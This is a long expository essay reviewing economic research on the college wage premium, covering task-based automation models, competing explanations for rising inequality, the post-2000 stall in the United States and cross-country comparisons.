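In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that calling computers skill-biased describes a correlation without explaining it, and proposed an explanation based on what computers can do. Computers follow written instructions, so they can take over what the paper calls routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules. Examples include bookkeeping and monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Other tasks are nonroutine because people do them without being able to state the rules, such as solving a new problem, persuading a client, managing staff, driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting. Software has since begun to do the last two.

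Computers replace people in routine tasks but make people in analytical work more productive, since a lawyer who can search the case law in minutes does better research. Autor, Levy and Murnane put this into a short model:

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1 − β) × *A*^β

*Q* is output, *R* is routine labour, *C* is computer capital, *A* is labour in nonroutine analytical and interactive tasks, and β is a number between 0 and 1. *R* and *C* are added together because a computer and a clerk are perfect substitutes in routine work, but neither can replace *A*.

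Let *p* be the price of enough computing to do one unit of routine work. No firm will pay a clerk more than *p* for that unit, so routine pay falls with the price of computers. As *p* falls, firms buy more computing until its marginal product is down to *p*. Each hour of analytical work is then combined with more routine input, which raises its marginal product. If β is ½, the pay for a unit of analytical work is 1/(4*p*). When *p* falls from 0.50 to 0.25, routine pay halves to 0.25 and analytical pay doubles from 0.50 to 1.00. Earnings diverge less than that because some workers are able to switch to analytical work. Graduates have an advantage in analytical work, so demand for them rises.

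Autor, Levy and Murnane measured tasks with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government handbook that scores occupations on requirements such as mathematical reasoning, planning and directing activities, and finger dexterity. They ranked occupations on each score as of 1960 and used census and survey data to follow the average worker's position to 1998. Between 1970 and 1998, the average rose by 6.8 percentiles for analytical tasks and by 11.5 for interactive tasks such as managing people. The average fell by 8.7 percentiles for routine cognitive tasks and by 4.3 for routine manual tasks, after rising for both in the 1960s.

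The model implies that industries with a lot of routine work should adopt cheap computers most, and the data fit this. Industries with a routine task share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 had computer use about 13 points higher in 1997. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, the industries that computerised fastest also shifted fastest from routine tasks to analytical and interactive ones. In the 1990s, computerisation accounted for nearly all of the rise in analytical work within industries and all of the fall in routine work.

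Autor, Levy and Murnane found no significant link between computerisation and tasks in the 1960s. This partly answers a doubt about the earlier industry studies, in which graduates had already been gaining ground in the industries that would later computerise. The result is weaker with broader composite scores, because one of the four measures did show a link in the 1960s and routine cognitive work showed one only in the 1990s. But tasks shifted among workers at every level of education, so the shift can't simply reflect firms finding work for a growing number of graduates.

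From these task changes they calculated that computerisation explains 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college labour from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that comes from changes in what people did within the same occupation, such as a secretary who types less and organises more. An earlier working paper of the same title, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001), put the share at 30 to 40 percent, using the handbook's raw scores instead of percentile ranks. The direction of the effect is well established, but its estimated size depends a good deal on how researchers convert job descriptions into scores.

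### Automation and the pay of displaced workers

The real pay of young men with only a high school diploma fell sharply in the 1980s. Computers that only made graduates more productive would not explain this fall. In the supply and demand model, the pay of non-graduates rises with total output, so both groups would gain, though by different amounts. But a technology that takes tasks away from a group can lower its real pay.

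Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built their estimate on this idea. Their measure, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"*, define, is task displacement. For a given group of workers it adds up, over all industries:

(share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (how concentrated the group is in the industry's routine jobs, relative to the average worker there) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share)

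The labour share is the part of an industry's income that goes to workers, and it tends to fall when machines take over tasks. Suppose the car industry's labour share falls by 20 percent. If machine operators earn 40 percent of their pay in that industry and are 1.5 times as concentrated in its routine jobs as the average car worker, their displacement from it is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20, or 12 percent. If engineers also earn 40 percent of their pay there but are half as concentrated in routine jobs as the average, their displacement is 4 percent.

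Acemoglu and Restrepo then compared displacement with the change in real pay across hundreds of groups defined by education, sex, age and ethnicity. Groups with more displacement had much worse pay growth. Acemoglu says in an article on Robohub, a robotics news site, that displacement alone explains 50 to 70 percent of the changes in inequality between groups from 1980 to about 2016. The technologies behind the displacement include self-checkout machines, call-centre systems and assembly-line equipment.

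Because a labour share can also fall for reasons other than automation, such as growing market power or weaker unions, Acemoglu and Restrepo also ran the calculation with only the part of the fall that automation accounts for. The working paper version, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021), reports that market power and the decline of unions do not seem to have played a major role. Acemoglu and Restrepo also traced the knock-on effects as displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks and industries grow or shrink. They found that automation can change relative pay a great deal while adding only modestly to productivity, which helps to explain why decades of new machinery raised average wages so little.

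Acemoglu and Restrepo's 50 to 70 percent is not comparable with the 62 percent of the premium's swing that Autor, Goldin and Katz attributed to slower growth in the supply of graduates. Autor, Goldin and Katz explained why the premium behaved differently after 1979 than before, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why some groups' pay grew faster than others' after 1980. If automation had continued at the same pace before and after 1979, it could account for most of the differences in pay growth between groups but none of the change in the premium's trend.

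### Pencils

The most famous objection concerns Krueger's 1993 finding that people who used a computer at work earned more than otherwise similar people who did not. The gap was 19 percent in 1984 and 22 percent in 1993 (17 and 20 log points). DiNardo and Pischke (1997) found much the same gap among German workers for people who used a pencil or worked sitting down. Using a pencil is unlikely to raise pay by that much. People who sit at desks with pencils tend to have better-paid jobs and more of the abilities that employers reward, and the same is probably true of people who use computers.

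The pencil problem undermines the wage gap between computer users and other workers as a measure of what computer skills are worth. It does much less damage to the industry evidence, because in Autor, Katz and Krueger's account computers changed how firms organise work, which favoured educated workers whether or not they used computers themselves. A version of the problem still applies to industries, since those that buy computers differ from those that do not. The Norwegian rollout is therefore stronger evidence than another correlation would be.

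### The slowdown of the 1990s

Card and DiNardo (2002) argued that the timing of the rise in wage inequality does not fit computers as the cause. Inequality rose fast in the early 1980s and much more slowly in the 1990s, although computers kept spreading and the internet arrived. If computers were the cause, inequality should have risen more in the 1990s.

The slowdown is real, and it had already surprised Autor, Katz and Krueger. On their preferred assumptions, relative demand for graduates grew by 4.6 log points a year in the 1980s and 2.9 a year from 1990 to 1996. Some of the slowdown was unrelated to computers, because cuts in military spending shrank defence manufacturers, which employ many graduates. Within industries, demand growth slowed less, from 3.4 log points a year to 2.7. But it still slowed while computer use was rising quickly and, according to Autor, Levy and Murnane, tasks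 were shifting faster than ever.

There is good evidence that computers and the technologies before them kept raising the demand for graduates over many decades. Card and DiNardo's objection seriously weakens the separate claim that computers made demand accelerate in the 1980s and so caused the surge in the premium. Slower growth in the supply of graduates, weaker wage-setting institutions or both must explain much of that decade's surge.

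### Minimum wages and unions

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) used American pay data for 1979 and 1988 to estimate what the 1988 distribution of wages would have been if union membership and the real minimum wage had stayed at their 1979 levels. They reweighted the people in the survey so that a union member in 1988, for example, counted for more if the membership rate had fallen among similar workers. They found that the erosion of the minimum wage by inflation explained a substantial part of the rise in inequality, especially among women, and that the decline of unions also contributed.

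Part of their finding concerns inequality in general more than the graduate premium. A minimum wage mostly raises the pay of the lowest-paid workers, many of whom did not finish high school, so when it falls, the gap between the bottom and the middle widens more than the gap between graduates and people with a high school diploma. Unions affect the premium more directly, because they raised the pay of the factory workers with whom graduates are compared.

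Weaker institutions do not explain why firms moved towards graduates even as graduates became more expensive. Autor, Katz and Krueger add that industries in most other rich countries also shifted towards skilled workers, including countries where unions and minimum wages held up better. Weaker institutions are still a good partial explanation of what firms paid, particularly in the early 1980s. Automation may have weakened unions as well as taking tasks away, because a union protects its members' pay best while their employer has no machine to replace them.

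### Trade

Imports from low-wage countries should hurt less-educated workers most. Most of the growth in graduate employment took place within industries, which is evidence against a large role for trade, but not conclusive, because trade can also raise the share of graduates within an industry. A clothing firm that moves its sewing abroad and keeps its designers at home employs a larger share of graduates, even if the size of its industry does not change.

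Autor, Katz and Krueger tested the effect of trade directly in 450 manufacturing industries. The skilled workers' share of pay grew by 0.13 percentage points a year in the 1970s and by 0.38 in the 1980s. Computers rose from 2.6 to 5.7 percent of investment over the same period, and that increase accounts for 36 percent of the acceleration if the link is causal. Growth in imports had no clear connection with the shift. Outsourcing abroad seemed to matter a good deal, but little once they accounted for computer investment. Industries that exported more did shift faster towards skilled workers. Trade probably contributed something in manufacturing, but most Americans worked in services, where the shift towards graduates had begun earlier.

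### A bias that depends on the technology

The task account explains why computers favoured graduates, but it also implies that other advanced technologies may not. Autor, Levy and Murnane point out that the office machines of the nineteenth century, advanced for their time, sharply raised the demand for people to do routine information work, so clerical employment boomed. Computers later took over the same work, which hurt high school graduates in the clerical jobs that the earlier machines had helped to create.

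A technology's bias towards graduates can also fade while the technology stays the same. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025), in *New Technologies and the College Premium*, used the text of patents and job advertisements to follow technologies from invention into the workplace. They found that employers at first look disproportionately for graduates to work with a new technology, but do so less as it ages and becomes standardised. On this view, graduates' advantage is that they learn new things quickly, so the premium depends on how fast new technologies arrive. Hassan and colleagues estimate that the demand for graduates grew by 105 log points after 1980 and that a faster flow of new technologies explains a quarter of this growth. They attribute the rest to changes in production that their model does not explain, so the task account could still explain much of the growth.

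Francesco Caselli argued in 1999 that the new technologies of the 1910s were easy to learn and so narrowed pay gaps. This is hard to prove, because high schools were spreading in the same years and would have narrowed the gaps anyway, but the theory allows for it. Computers raised the graduate premium because they did the work that people could write rules for, while graduates mostly did other work. Katz notes that AI, unlike classical computing, can learn and may automate nonroutine tasks. If computer capital, *C*, in Autor, Levy and Murnane's equation replaced analytical labour instead of routine labour, the result would reverse, and analytical pay would fall with the price of the machine while routine pay rose.

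## Why the American premium stopped rising after 2000

The American premium hardly moved between 2000 and 2022. Bengali and colleagues estimate that the raw gap in weekly pay between bachelor's graduates and high school graduates stayed between 67 and 80 percent, falling slightly before the pandemic and rising slightly after it. High school graduates' real pay has changed little since the 1980s, so the premium mostly followed bachelor's graduates' pay, which grew through the 1980s and 1990s, began to drift down around 2000 and picked up during the recovery from the 2007–2009 recession. Within these averages, the real pay of men with only a high school diploma has mostly fallen since 1980, whereas women's pay has grown at both levels of education.

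The stall is also limited to the bachelor's degree. In *Has the College Wage Premium Continued to Rise?*, Ashworth and Ransom found that the extra pay for a postgraduate degree over a bachelor's was still rising gradually. That helps explain why Katz's series, which includes postgraduates, kept edging up until about 2015.

### Re-estimating the supply and demand model

In the supply and demand model, the premium can stall because the supply of graduates grows faster or because employers' demand for them grows more slowly. To find out which had happened, Bengali and colleagues used Card and Lemieux's version, which separates workers by age, and split each age group by sex because women had become such a large part of the graduate workforce. They estimated the premium in each of the 16 groups for 62 years between 1961 and 2023, and related it to the supply of graduates and a time trend that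 represents demand.

The model fits the years up to 1996 well. But when Bengali and colleagues ran it forward with the actual supply of graduates, its predictions were too high from the late 1990s on. By 2023 it predicted a premium of nearly 120 percent, about 25 log points above the actual 71 percent. They then fitted the model to the later years separately.

| | 1961–1996 | 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
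| Effect on the premium of 10 log points more relative supply | −4.0 log points | −1.7 log points |
| Implied elasticity of substitution | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Effect of demand on the premium | +2.0 log points a year | +0.5 log points a year |
| Supply growth at which the premium stays flat | 5.0 log points a year | about 3 log points a year |

After 1996, rising demand for graduates pushed up the premium only a quarter as much as before, so the number of graduates could grow much more slowly and still hold the premium steady.

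The elasticity of 6.0 is uncertain, because the standard error on the supply effect is large enough that the true elasticity could be anything from about 3 to more than 30. Even that range is probably too narrow, since national supply has only 27 yearly values in the later period, however many groups the economists create. When Bengali and colleagues used only the yearly averages, without the groups, they could not distinguish the effect of supply after 1996 from zero. The fall in the demand trend is more certain, because any elasticity in the usual range requires one to explain why the old model overshot.

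The preferred estimates cover the whole period and let the demand trend and the effect of supply change gradually. They split each year's change in the premium into a supply part, from changes in the numbers of workers, and a demand part, from changes in the trend and in the elasticity. Demand raised the premium by a steady amount each year until the mid-1980s and by less after that, then lowered it from about 2010. Supply lowered the premium sharply before the 1980s and less afterwards, and it seems to have raised the premium after about 2005.

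That last result can't be right, since it would mean that a larger supply of graduates raises the premium. It arises because the curve that Bengali and colleagues fitted for the effect of supply crosses zero near the end of the period, and they advise against reading much into it. But it also makes their dating of the turn in demand less reliable. The supply and demand parts have to add up to the model's change in the premium, so if the supply part is too high, the demand part is too low. Demand growth clearly slowed, but it is much less clear whether demand pulled the premium down after 2010.

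Job advertisements offer a check that doesn't depend on the model. Bengali and colleagues used online postings collected by the data firm Lightcast and took the minimum education each one asked for, or the usual requirement for the occupation if it gave none. The Minneapolis Fed reports that there were 1.2 postings that required a degree for every one that didn't in 2010, and only 0.6 in 2020. The fall is consistent with slower demand, but its size is hard to interpret. Employers can more easily insist on degrees when unemployment is high, as it was in 2010, and the ratio would also fall if more shops and warehouses began to advertise online. The Lightcast data start in 2010, so they can't show whether the decline began when the premium stalled.

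### The supply-side reply

The premium can stay flat despite strong demand if the supply of graduates grows fast enough. Autor (2018) points out in *Comment on "Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium"* that supply growth sped up after 2004. The relative supply of graduates grew by 4.3 log points a year from 1963 to 1982, 1.8 from 1982 to 2004 and 2.6 from 2004 to 2012. He estimated that if growth had stayed at 1.8 after 2004, the premium would have risen by 5.5 log points by 2012, compared with 1.7 in his main estimate.

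Many of the additional graduates were women. Bengali and colleagues found that the supply of college-educated women accelerated after 2000, especially among the young. Their labour supply overtook that of women with a high school education around 2010 and was almost 50 percent larger by 2023. Among men, the two education groups reached equal supply only at the end of the period. Women now make up about half of the graduate workforce, up from under 40 percent in the early 1960s. Employers can easily substitute between men and women with the same education (the elasticity between the age and sex groups is about 9 to 13), so the growth in female graduates also held down the premium for men.

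How much the extra graduates lowered the premium depends on the elasticity of substitution. In Autor's calculation, they lowered it by nearly 4 log points in eight years. With an elasticity of 6.0, they would have lowered it by about 1 log point.

Autor accepts that growth in demand slowed, but he dates the slowdown to around 1992 and regards it as the real puzzle. When he fitted the basic model to data up to 1992, it implied that the premium would rise by 30.4 log points between 1992 and 2012, but it rose by only 11.6. Growing demand added 2.80 log points a year to the premium before 1992 and 1.84 a year afterwards, a drop of about a third. He found almost no sign of another break around 2000.

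Autor's figures suggest that demand was the bigger cause of the slowdown. Slower growth in demand for graduates took almost 1 log point a year off the growth of the premium, and faster growth in supply after 2004 took off about half as much. A full explanation of the stall in the 2000s therefore also has to cover why demand growth slowed.

### Computing investment and the job ladder

Beaudry, Green and Sand argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that firms needed so many graduates in the 1980s and 1990s because they were redesigning their jobs and procedures around computers. Firms had to do this to get much out of the technology, and it took managers, professionals and technical staff. Beaudry and colleagues treat such cognitive work as an investment in organisational capital, which helps to produce output for years. Once a firm has enough of this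 capital, it needs cognitive workers only to maintain it.

Suppose a firm has 100 units of organisational capital, a tenth of which wears out each year, so it needs 10 units of cognitive work a year for upkeep. Computers then make it worthwhile to have 200 units of capital. If the firm adds 20 a year for five years, it needs 30 units of work in the first year and 38 in the fifth, because upkeep grows with the stock. After that it needs only 20 a year, for upkeep. Demand for cognitive work ends up twice as high as before computers but only about half as high as at its peak.

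Beaudry and colleagues place the peak around 2000, the year of the technology bust. Investment in computers and software rose as a share of American output from 1960 to 2000 and then fell, because hardware's share dropped sharply and software's stopped growing. Most of the change in cognitive employment between the 1990s and the 2000s happened within all industries at once, as we would expect if the cause was a technology that every industry uses. But management services, which includes the consultants and computer services firms that others hire to install new systems, stands out because it grew strongly in the 1990s and shrank in the 2000s. If it had kept growing at its 1990s pace, the share of young graduates in cognitive occupations would not have fallen after 2000.

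This account also explains how demand for graduates could fall without the premium falling much. Graduates who could no longer get professional jobs took clerical and service jobs, pushing less-educated applicants into lower-skilled jobs or out of work. Pay and job prospects worsened for both groups, so the gap between them changed less than either group's position. Beaudry and colleagues found that 78 percent of high school graduates aged 25 to 54 had a job in 1996 and 71 percent in 2013, although their real wages were about the same in both years. They argue that the housing boom hid much of this damage between 2003 and 2006 by creating construction jobs.

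Autor's dating of the slowdown in demand for graduates to 1992 is the main difficulty for Beaudry and colleagues' model. Investment in computers was growing extraordinarily fast at the time, and the model implies that demand should have been near its strongest. But Beaudry and colleagues also present evidence on jobs and occupations, which Autor's dating doesn't cover. Graduates could have moved into lower-ranking jobs even if demand for them had begun to slow earlier.

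### Technologies that become ordinary

Employers' fading preference for graduates as a technology ages offers another reason for the stall. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, build this pattern into a model of the whole economy. In its simplest version, the premium follows the same equation as in the race model:

ln *W* = (1/σ) × [ln(*A*ᴳ/*A*ᴺ) − ln(*G*/*N*)]

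*A*ᴳ is the sum of the weights that the technologies in use give to graduates, each multiplied by that technology's share of the economy, and *A*ᴺ is the same sum for non-graduates. Demand here depends on how old the technologies in use are, so it is no longer a residual.

In this model, a permanently faster pace of invention raises the premium only temporarily. Suppose half of the economy uses new technologies, which put a weight of 0.6 on graduates, and half uses old ones, with a weight of 0.3. *A*ᴳ is then 0.45 and *A*ᴺ is 0.55. If the number of new technologies doubles, they make up two-thirds of the economy, and *A*ᴳ and *A*ᴺ both become 0.50. Relative demand for graduates rises by 20 log points, and with σ at 1.4 the premium rises by 14 log points. If the faster pace continues, the number of old technologies eventually doubles too. The economy is then split evenly between new and old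 technologies again, and the premium returns to its original level.

To measure the pace, Hassan and colleagues needed a list of technologies with dates. An earlier draft by Hassan and colleagues describes how they built it:

1. They searched American patents for two-word phrases that were not in common use in English before 1930, such as "fiber optic", and kept those that at least 100 patents mention.
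2. They entered each phrase into Wikipedia's search engine and kept it if one of the top five results was an article about a technology.
3. They dated a technology to the first year in which at least 100 patents had mentioned it and the number was about to double within five years.
4. They looked for the phrases in 300 million online job advertisements, and gave each advertisement the share of graduates in its occupation in 2010. A judge's job counts as 98 percent graduate and a paralegal's as 45 percent.

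*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (NBER, 2026) covers 6,259 technologies, according to its summary. The share of jobs associated with a technology that require a degree falls from 57 percent at first to 34 percent 80 years later. The number of new technologies was 25 to 30 a year until 1970, rose to nearly 250 in the late 1980s and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. A technology's share of employment peaks 35 years after it appears, so the many technologies introduced in the 1980s kept raising the premium for decades after invention slowed.

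In Hassan and colleagues' model, this burst raises the premium by 32 percent (about 28 log points) between 1980 and 2010, after which the premium flattens and starts to fall in the 2010s. The draft puts the actual rise at 28 log points too, but this match is limited evidence for the model because the exercise holds the supply of graduates fixed. In the draft's full accounting, the growth in supply would have lowered the premium by 80 log points, and changes in production that the model doesn't explain raised it by the same amount. The burst alone matches the actual rise only because these two effects happened to cancel out.

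The ageing pattern is better supported. The job advertisements cover little more than a decade, so most of the evidence compares old technologies with new ones, which could differ for reasons other than age. But when Hassan and colleagues followed the same technologies over those years, demand for graduates still fell as the technologies aged. In a separate study described by the NBER, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller looked at new job titles in census records. Titles that appeared between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 log points more than otherwise similar work, while titles from the 1970s paid slightly less. The premium for new work was about four times as large when the work was linked to a technology. This premium is for new skills in general, not for degrees, but it also faded with age.

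The draft forecasts that the premium will be only halfway back to its old level by 2080. This assumes that the pace of invention did not change after 2007, when the draft's data series ends, so the forecast leaves out generative AI and everything else invented since.

### Non-graduates as closer substitutes

Another explanation is that employers have become more willing to hire high school graduates for work that used to go to college graduates, which is what the rising elasticity found by Bengali and colleagues means. The Minneapolis Fed links this change to growing familiarity with computers. Using one was once a skill that mostly college graduates had, but 91 percent of Americans now own a smartphone.

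A higher elasticity has two opposite effects on the premium. Each additional graduate lowers graduate pay by less, which should push the premium up, but graduates also earn less for being scarce. In the race model, scarcity contributes −(1/σ) × ln(*G*/*N*) to the premium. When there is half as much graduate labour as non-graduate labour, this contribution is 28 log points if σ is 2.5 and 12 if σ is 6. When the two are equal, it is zero whatever the value of σ. By Bengali and colleagues' simplest count, graduate labour overtook high school labour around 2018. If that is the right way to count, greater substitutability can help to explain a stall in the 2000s and early 2010s but not a fall in the 2020s.

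The idea that college and high school graduates became closer substitutes also overlaps with the other demand explanations. If technologies become standard, as in Hassan and colleagues' model, high school graduates can do more of the work that goes with them, and the two groups would look like closer substitutes in national data. The same would happen if college graduates moved into clerical jobs and competed directly with people who had no degree. Researchers can't separate these explanations using wage records alone, because each one appears there as weaker demand for college graduates.

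### Changes in the workers

All of these explanations assume that graduates and non-graduates are much the same kinds of people from one decade to the next. Fonseca and colleagues, who trace the premium to changes in workers' efficiency, drop that assumption and find that recent cohorts start work with fewer skills and learn more slowly than earlier ones. Since the 2000s the quality of college-educated workers has stagnated, while that of workers without college has declined faster.

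If the skills of non-graduates were deteriorating faster than those of graduates, the pay gap should have kept widening, so a flat gap would imply that some other force was pulling it down. In the model, college-educated men would have earned 3 to 3.5 times as much as other men in 2020, compared with the actual 1.9 times, if college attendance and the relative price of skill had not responded to these changes.

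The study covers only men and counts those with some college as college-educated, so it does not measure the same premium as Bengali and colleagues. Its elasticity of about 2 is also far from 6.0. The decline in quality is hard to check, because a cohort's pay may rise slowly if its members learned little or if the job market was weak, and researchers can separate the two explanations only by using the model.

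### The stall and generative AI

A fall in the premium after 2022 is not by itself evidence of an AI effect. Generative AI came into wide use only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by then demand for graduates had been growing slowly for two decades, or three by Autor's dating. Leila Bengali told the Minneapolis Fed that the pattern did not emerge in the last few years and that she would not attribute it specifically to AI. In Hassan and colleagues' model, which does not include AI, the premium starts falling in the 2010s. Pay for the lowest-paid workers also rose quickly after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI.

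The speed of the fall needs explaining, because hourly data show a drop of 5.1 log points in four years after two decades of near-stability. Whether demand for graduates must have fallen to produce that drop again depends on the elasticity of substitution. If demand had stopped growing in 2022 while supply kept growing at 2.6 log points a year, its pace from 2004 to 2012, Autor's elasticity of about 1.6 implies that the premium would have fallen by 6.5 log points by 2026, more than it did. With an elasticity of 6.0, the premium would have fallen by less than 2 log points, so demand must have dropped outright. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín calculate that AI exposure accounts for about 28 percent of the fall, or 1.4 log points, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, but they call the calculation noncausal.

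## How the premium moved in other advanced economies

Graduates out-earn people who stopped at high school in every rich country, but the gap is much wider in some than in others. In the newest OECD data, mostly for 2024 and charted by Voronoi in October 2026, it averages 54 percent across 35 member countries. It is 18 percent in Norway, 23 percent in Denmark and 25 percent in Sweden, compared with 70 percent in the United States and 150 percent in Colombia. These figures count any tertiary qualification, including two-year degrees. In *Education at a Glance 2025* (Schleicher, 2025), which used 2023 data, only South Africa, Chile, Costa Rica and Argentina ranked above the United States, and none of them is among the richest economies.

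The average has barely changed in a decade. In 2015 it was 56 percent and the American gap was 74 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Earnings of tertiary-educated workers relative to workers with upper-secondary education, 2015*. The gap appears to have widened in Sweden, from 17 to 25 percent, and narrowed in Norway, from 28 to 18. But the newer figures cover only full-time, full-year workers, and the 2015 chart has no such limit, so changes of that size may come from the difference in definition.

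The OECD has changed its view of the trend. *What are the earnings advantages from education*, written after the 2008 financial crisis, concluded that rising numbers of graduates did not seem to have eroded the value of qualifications. A later brief, *How does the earnings advantage of tertiary-educated workers evolve across generations*, reported that as tertiary education expanded, graduates' earnings advantage had shrunk in many countries, for older graduates as well as younger ones.

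### Britain's flat premium

Britain is the hardest case for the race model to explain. *The U.K. as a Technological Follower* (Blundell, Green and Jin, 2022) shows that the share of people with a university degree tripled between 1993 and 2015, yet the premium hardly changed.

If the graduate share rose from 12 to 36 percent, the ratio of graduates to non-graduates rose from 0.14 to 0.56, or by 142 log points. In the race model, that increase alone lowers the premium by 89 log points if the elasticity of substitution is 1.6, and by 30 even if it is 4.8. To keep the premium flat, demand for graduates would have had to grow by 6.4 log points a year for 22 years. That is about 1.5 times the 4.2 a year that Autor, Goldin and Katz's elasticity implies for the United States between 1979 and 1999. Demand would also have had to keep pace with supply throughout, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

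Blundell and colleagues first checked whether the expansion had changed who the graduates were. If universities admitted weaker students, the average graduate should have become less productive, making a flat premium even more surprising. But many of the extra students were among the ablest of those who would once have stopped at school, so the average non-graduate would have become less productive too. Blundell and colleagues found that these changes in composition could not explain the pattern.

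*Working in an Immaterial World* (O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi, 2026) fits the race model to British data for 1993 to 2016, with controls for age and region. Most of the coefficients had the opposite sign to the one the model predicts. A larger supply of graduates was associated with a higher premium, and the technology term was mostly negative, though few of these estimates differed significantly from zero.

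Blundell and colleagues' explanation is that firms reorganised because graduates had become plentiful. In their model, a firm can centralise, leaving decisions to a few managers, or decentralise, letting employees use information technology to make more decisions themselves. Decentralising requires more graduates. American firms had developed this approach first, so British firms could copy it as soon as they could hire enough graduates.

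A simple example shows why this keeps the premium flat. A centralised team has one graduate and four non-graduates and produces £84 of output an hour. A decentralised team has three graduates and two non-graduates and produces £102. Competition pushes pay to the point where each kind of team just covers its wage bill. If *w*ᴳ is a graduate's hourly pay and *w*ᴺ a non-graduate's, then:

*w*ᴳ + 4*w*ᴺ = 84

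3*w*ᴳ + 2*w*ᴺ = 102

The two equations have only one solution, wages of £24 for graduates and £15 for non-graduates, a premium of 60 percent. The number of graduates does not appear in either equation. When graduates rise from 30 to 50 percent of workers, the share of teams that are decentralised rises from a quarter to three quarters. The extra graduates all find work at the old wage because more firms switch to decentralised teams, which need more graduates.

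In the example, the process ends once 60 percent of workers are graduates, because every team is then decentralised and no firm is left to switch. After that, extra graduates lower the premium, as in the race model. So a flat premium in Britain would not be evidence that the country can keep adding graduates indefinitely without lowering their pay.

Blundell and colleagues argue that the British data fit this model better than two rivals. In the first, technology favours graduates for reasons unrelated to their supply, which requires the coincidence described above. In the second, inventors respond to the growing number of graduates by designing technology for them, which is less plausible for a country that mostly adopts technology invented elsewhere.

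O'Mahony and colleagues offer mixed evidence on the model. They measured firms' spending on organisation, staff training and brands, which they call economic competencies, as a share of all capital services. The share fell in most of the eight countries they studied but rose in Britain, as we would expect if British firms were reorganising. But when they dropped the United States from their sample and re-estimated the effects of technology on the premium, the results changed little, so they saw no strong evidence that leaders and followers differ. That test is weak because the full sample was already mostly European. They also assume that graduate supply has the same long-run effect in every country, while the claim about Britain is that the effect there was about zero.

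Later figures suggest that the premium declined slowly after its flat period. O'Mahony and colleagues find that British graduates earned on average 70 percent more than everyone else in 1995–2005 and 63 percent more in 2006–2019. On the OECD's measure, graduates earned 53 percent more in 2015 than people who had finished only upper secondary school, and in Schleicher's ranking for 2023 Britain was just below the OECD average. FE News reported in 2025 that young graduates earned 35 percent more than young people who stopped at upper secondary, and that young people with a master's or doctorate earned 57 percent more. These sources define graduates and the comparison group differently, so their figures do not form one series, but none of them suggests a rise.

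### Eight countries from 1995 to 2019

O'Mahony and colleagues made the widest recent comparison, covering the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Their data come from EUKLEMS, a database that breaks down national accounts by industry, and include the employment and pay of graduates and non-graduates in 17 industries in each country. The average premium peaked at 54 log points (72 percent) in 2000 and fell to 40 (about 50 percent) by 2019.

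| Country | Premium, 1995–2005 | Premium, 2006–2019 | Change in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 101% | 58% | −24.4 |
| Italy | 83% | 46% | −22.3 |
| France | 57% | 45% | −8.0 |
| United Kingdom | 70% | 63% | −4.4 |
| Spain | 52% | 48% | −3.0 |
| Finland | 43% | 41% | −1.1 |
| Germany | 75% | 75% | +0.1 |
| United States | 72% | 74% | +1.2 |

The premium fell in six of the eight countries, but Italy and the Netherlands account for three quarters of the fall in the average between the two periods. The premium was roughly flat in Finland and Spain. None of the European countries had a rise in these years comparable to the American one of the 1980s and 1990s, but the data start in 1995, so they don't cover earlier changes in Europe.

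The average premium was also lower after 2005 in 16 of the 17 industries, and in manufacturing it dropped from 91 to 72 percent. It rose slightly in education. Beaudry, Green and Sand had linked weaker demand for American graduates to the end of a boom in computing investment. O'Mahony and colleagues add that the European decline also began before the 2007 financial crisis, but they did not find that investment in information technology had weakened. The technology's share of capital rose in most countries, with Germany the main exception.

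They attribute most of the decline to supply. Graduates made up just under 25 percent of workers in 1995 and nearly 40 percent in 2019, so the ratio of graduates to non-graduates doubled. In their basic regression, each 1 percent rise in that ratio lowers graduates' pay relative to non-graduates' by about 0.21 percent. Doubling the ratio therefore lowers the premium by about 15 log points, about as much as it fell from its peak.

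The coefficient implies an elasticity of substitution of about 4.8. That is far above Katz and Murphy's estimate of 1.4 but close to the roughly 4 that Havranek and colleagues (2024) found after correcting published estimates for bias. However, in versions that let the premium adjust gradually, the elasticity ranges from 3.0, for the years after 2005, to 6.9. Crivellaro's earlier study of 12 European countries from 1994 to 2009 also found that a larger supply of graduates went with a lower premium, but the effect was about a tenth as strong.

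Some of the decline may reflect a change in the mix of non-graduates rather than a fall in the price of graduate skill. O'Mahony and colleagues compare graduates with all other workers. Workers with low qualifications fell from 36 to 18 percent of the workforce, while the share with intermediate qualifications changed little, so the low-qualified went from nearly half of all non-graduates to under a third. In the OECD brief from after the financial crisis, people without upper secondary education earned 24 percent less than people who had finished it. On that figure, the change in the mix alone would raise average non-graduate pay, and lower the premium, by about 5 log points, a third of the fall. This would appear in the regression as an effect of supply, because the number of graduates was rising in the same years.

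The timing of the decline is a further reason for caution. The latest release of EUKLEMS splits workers by education only from 2008, so O'Mahony and colleagues used older releases for the earlier years. They find that the decline became steeper after 2005 or 2006, close to where the releases join. The very large falls in Italy and the Netherlands, from premiums of 83 and 101 percent, are especially doubtful, although the OECD also finds declines in many countries.

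### Technology in the European data

Technology may still have favoured graduates while the premium declined. O'Mahony and colleagues measured technology by what firms had invested in, rather than relying on the usual time trend. A 10 percent rise in information technology's share of capital went with a premium about half a log point higher in the basic regression and 1.6 log points higher after 2005. Once the equation included these measures, the time trend was no longer significant. The investment measures are a better test of technology's effect than the race model's residual, but the correlation does not prove that the investment caused the higher premium.

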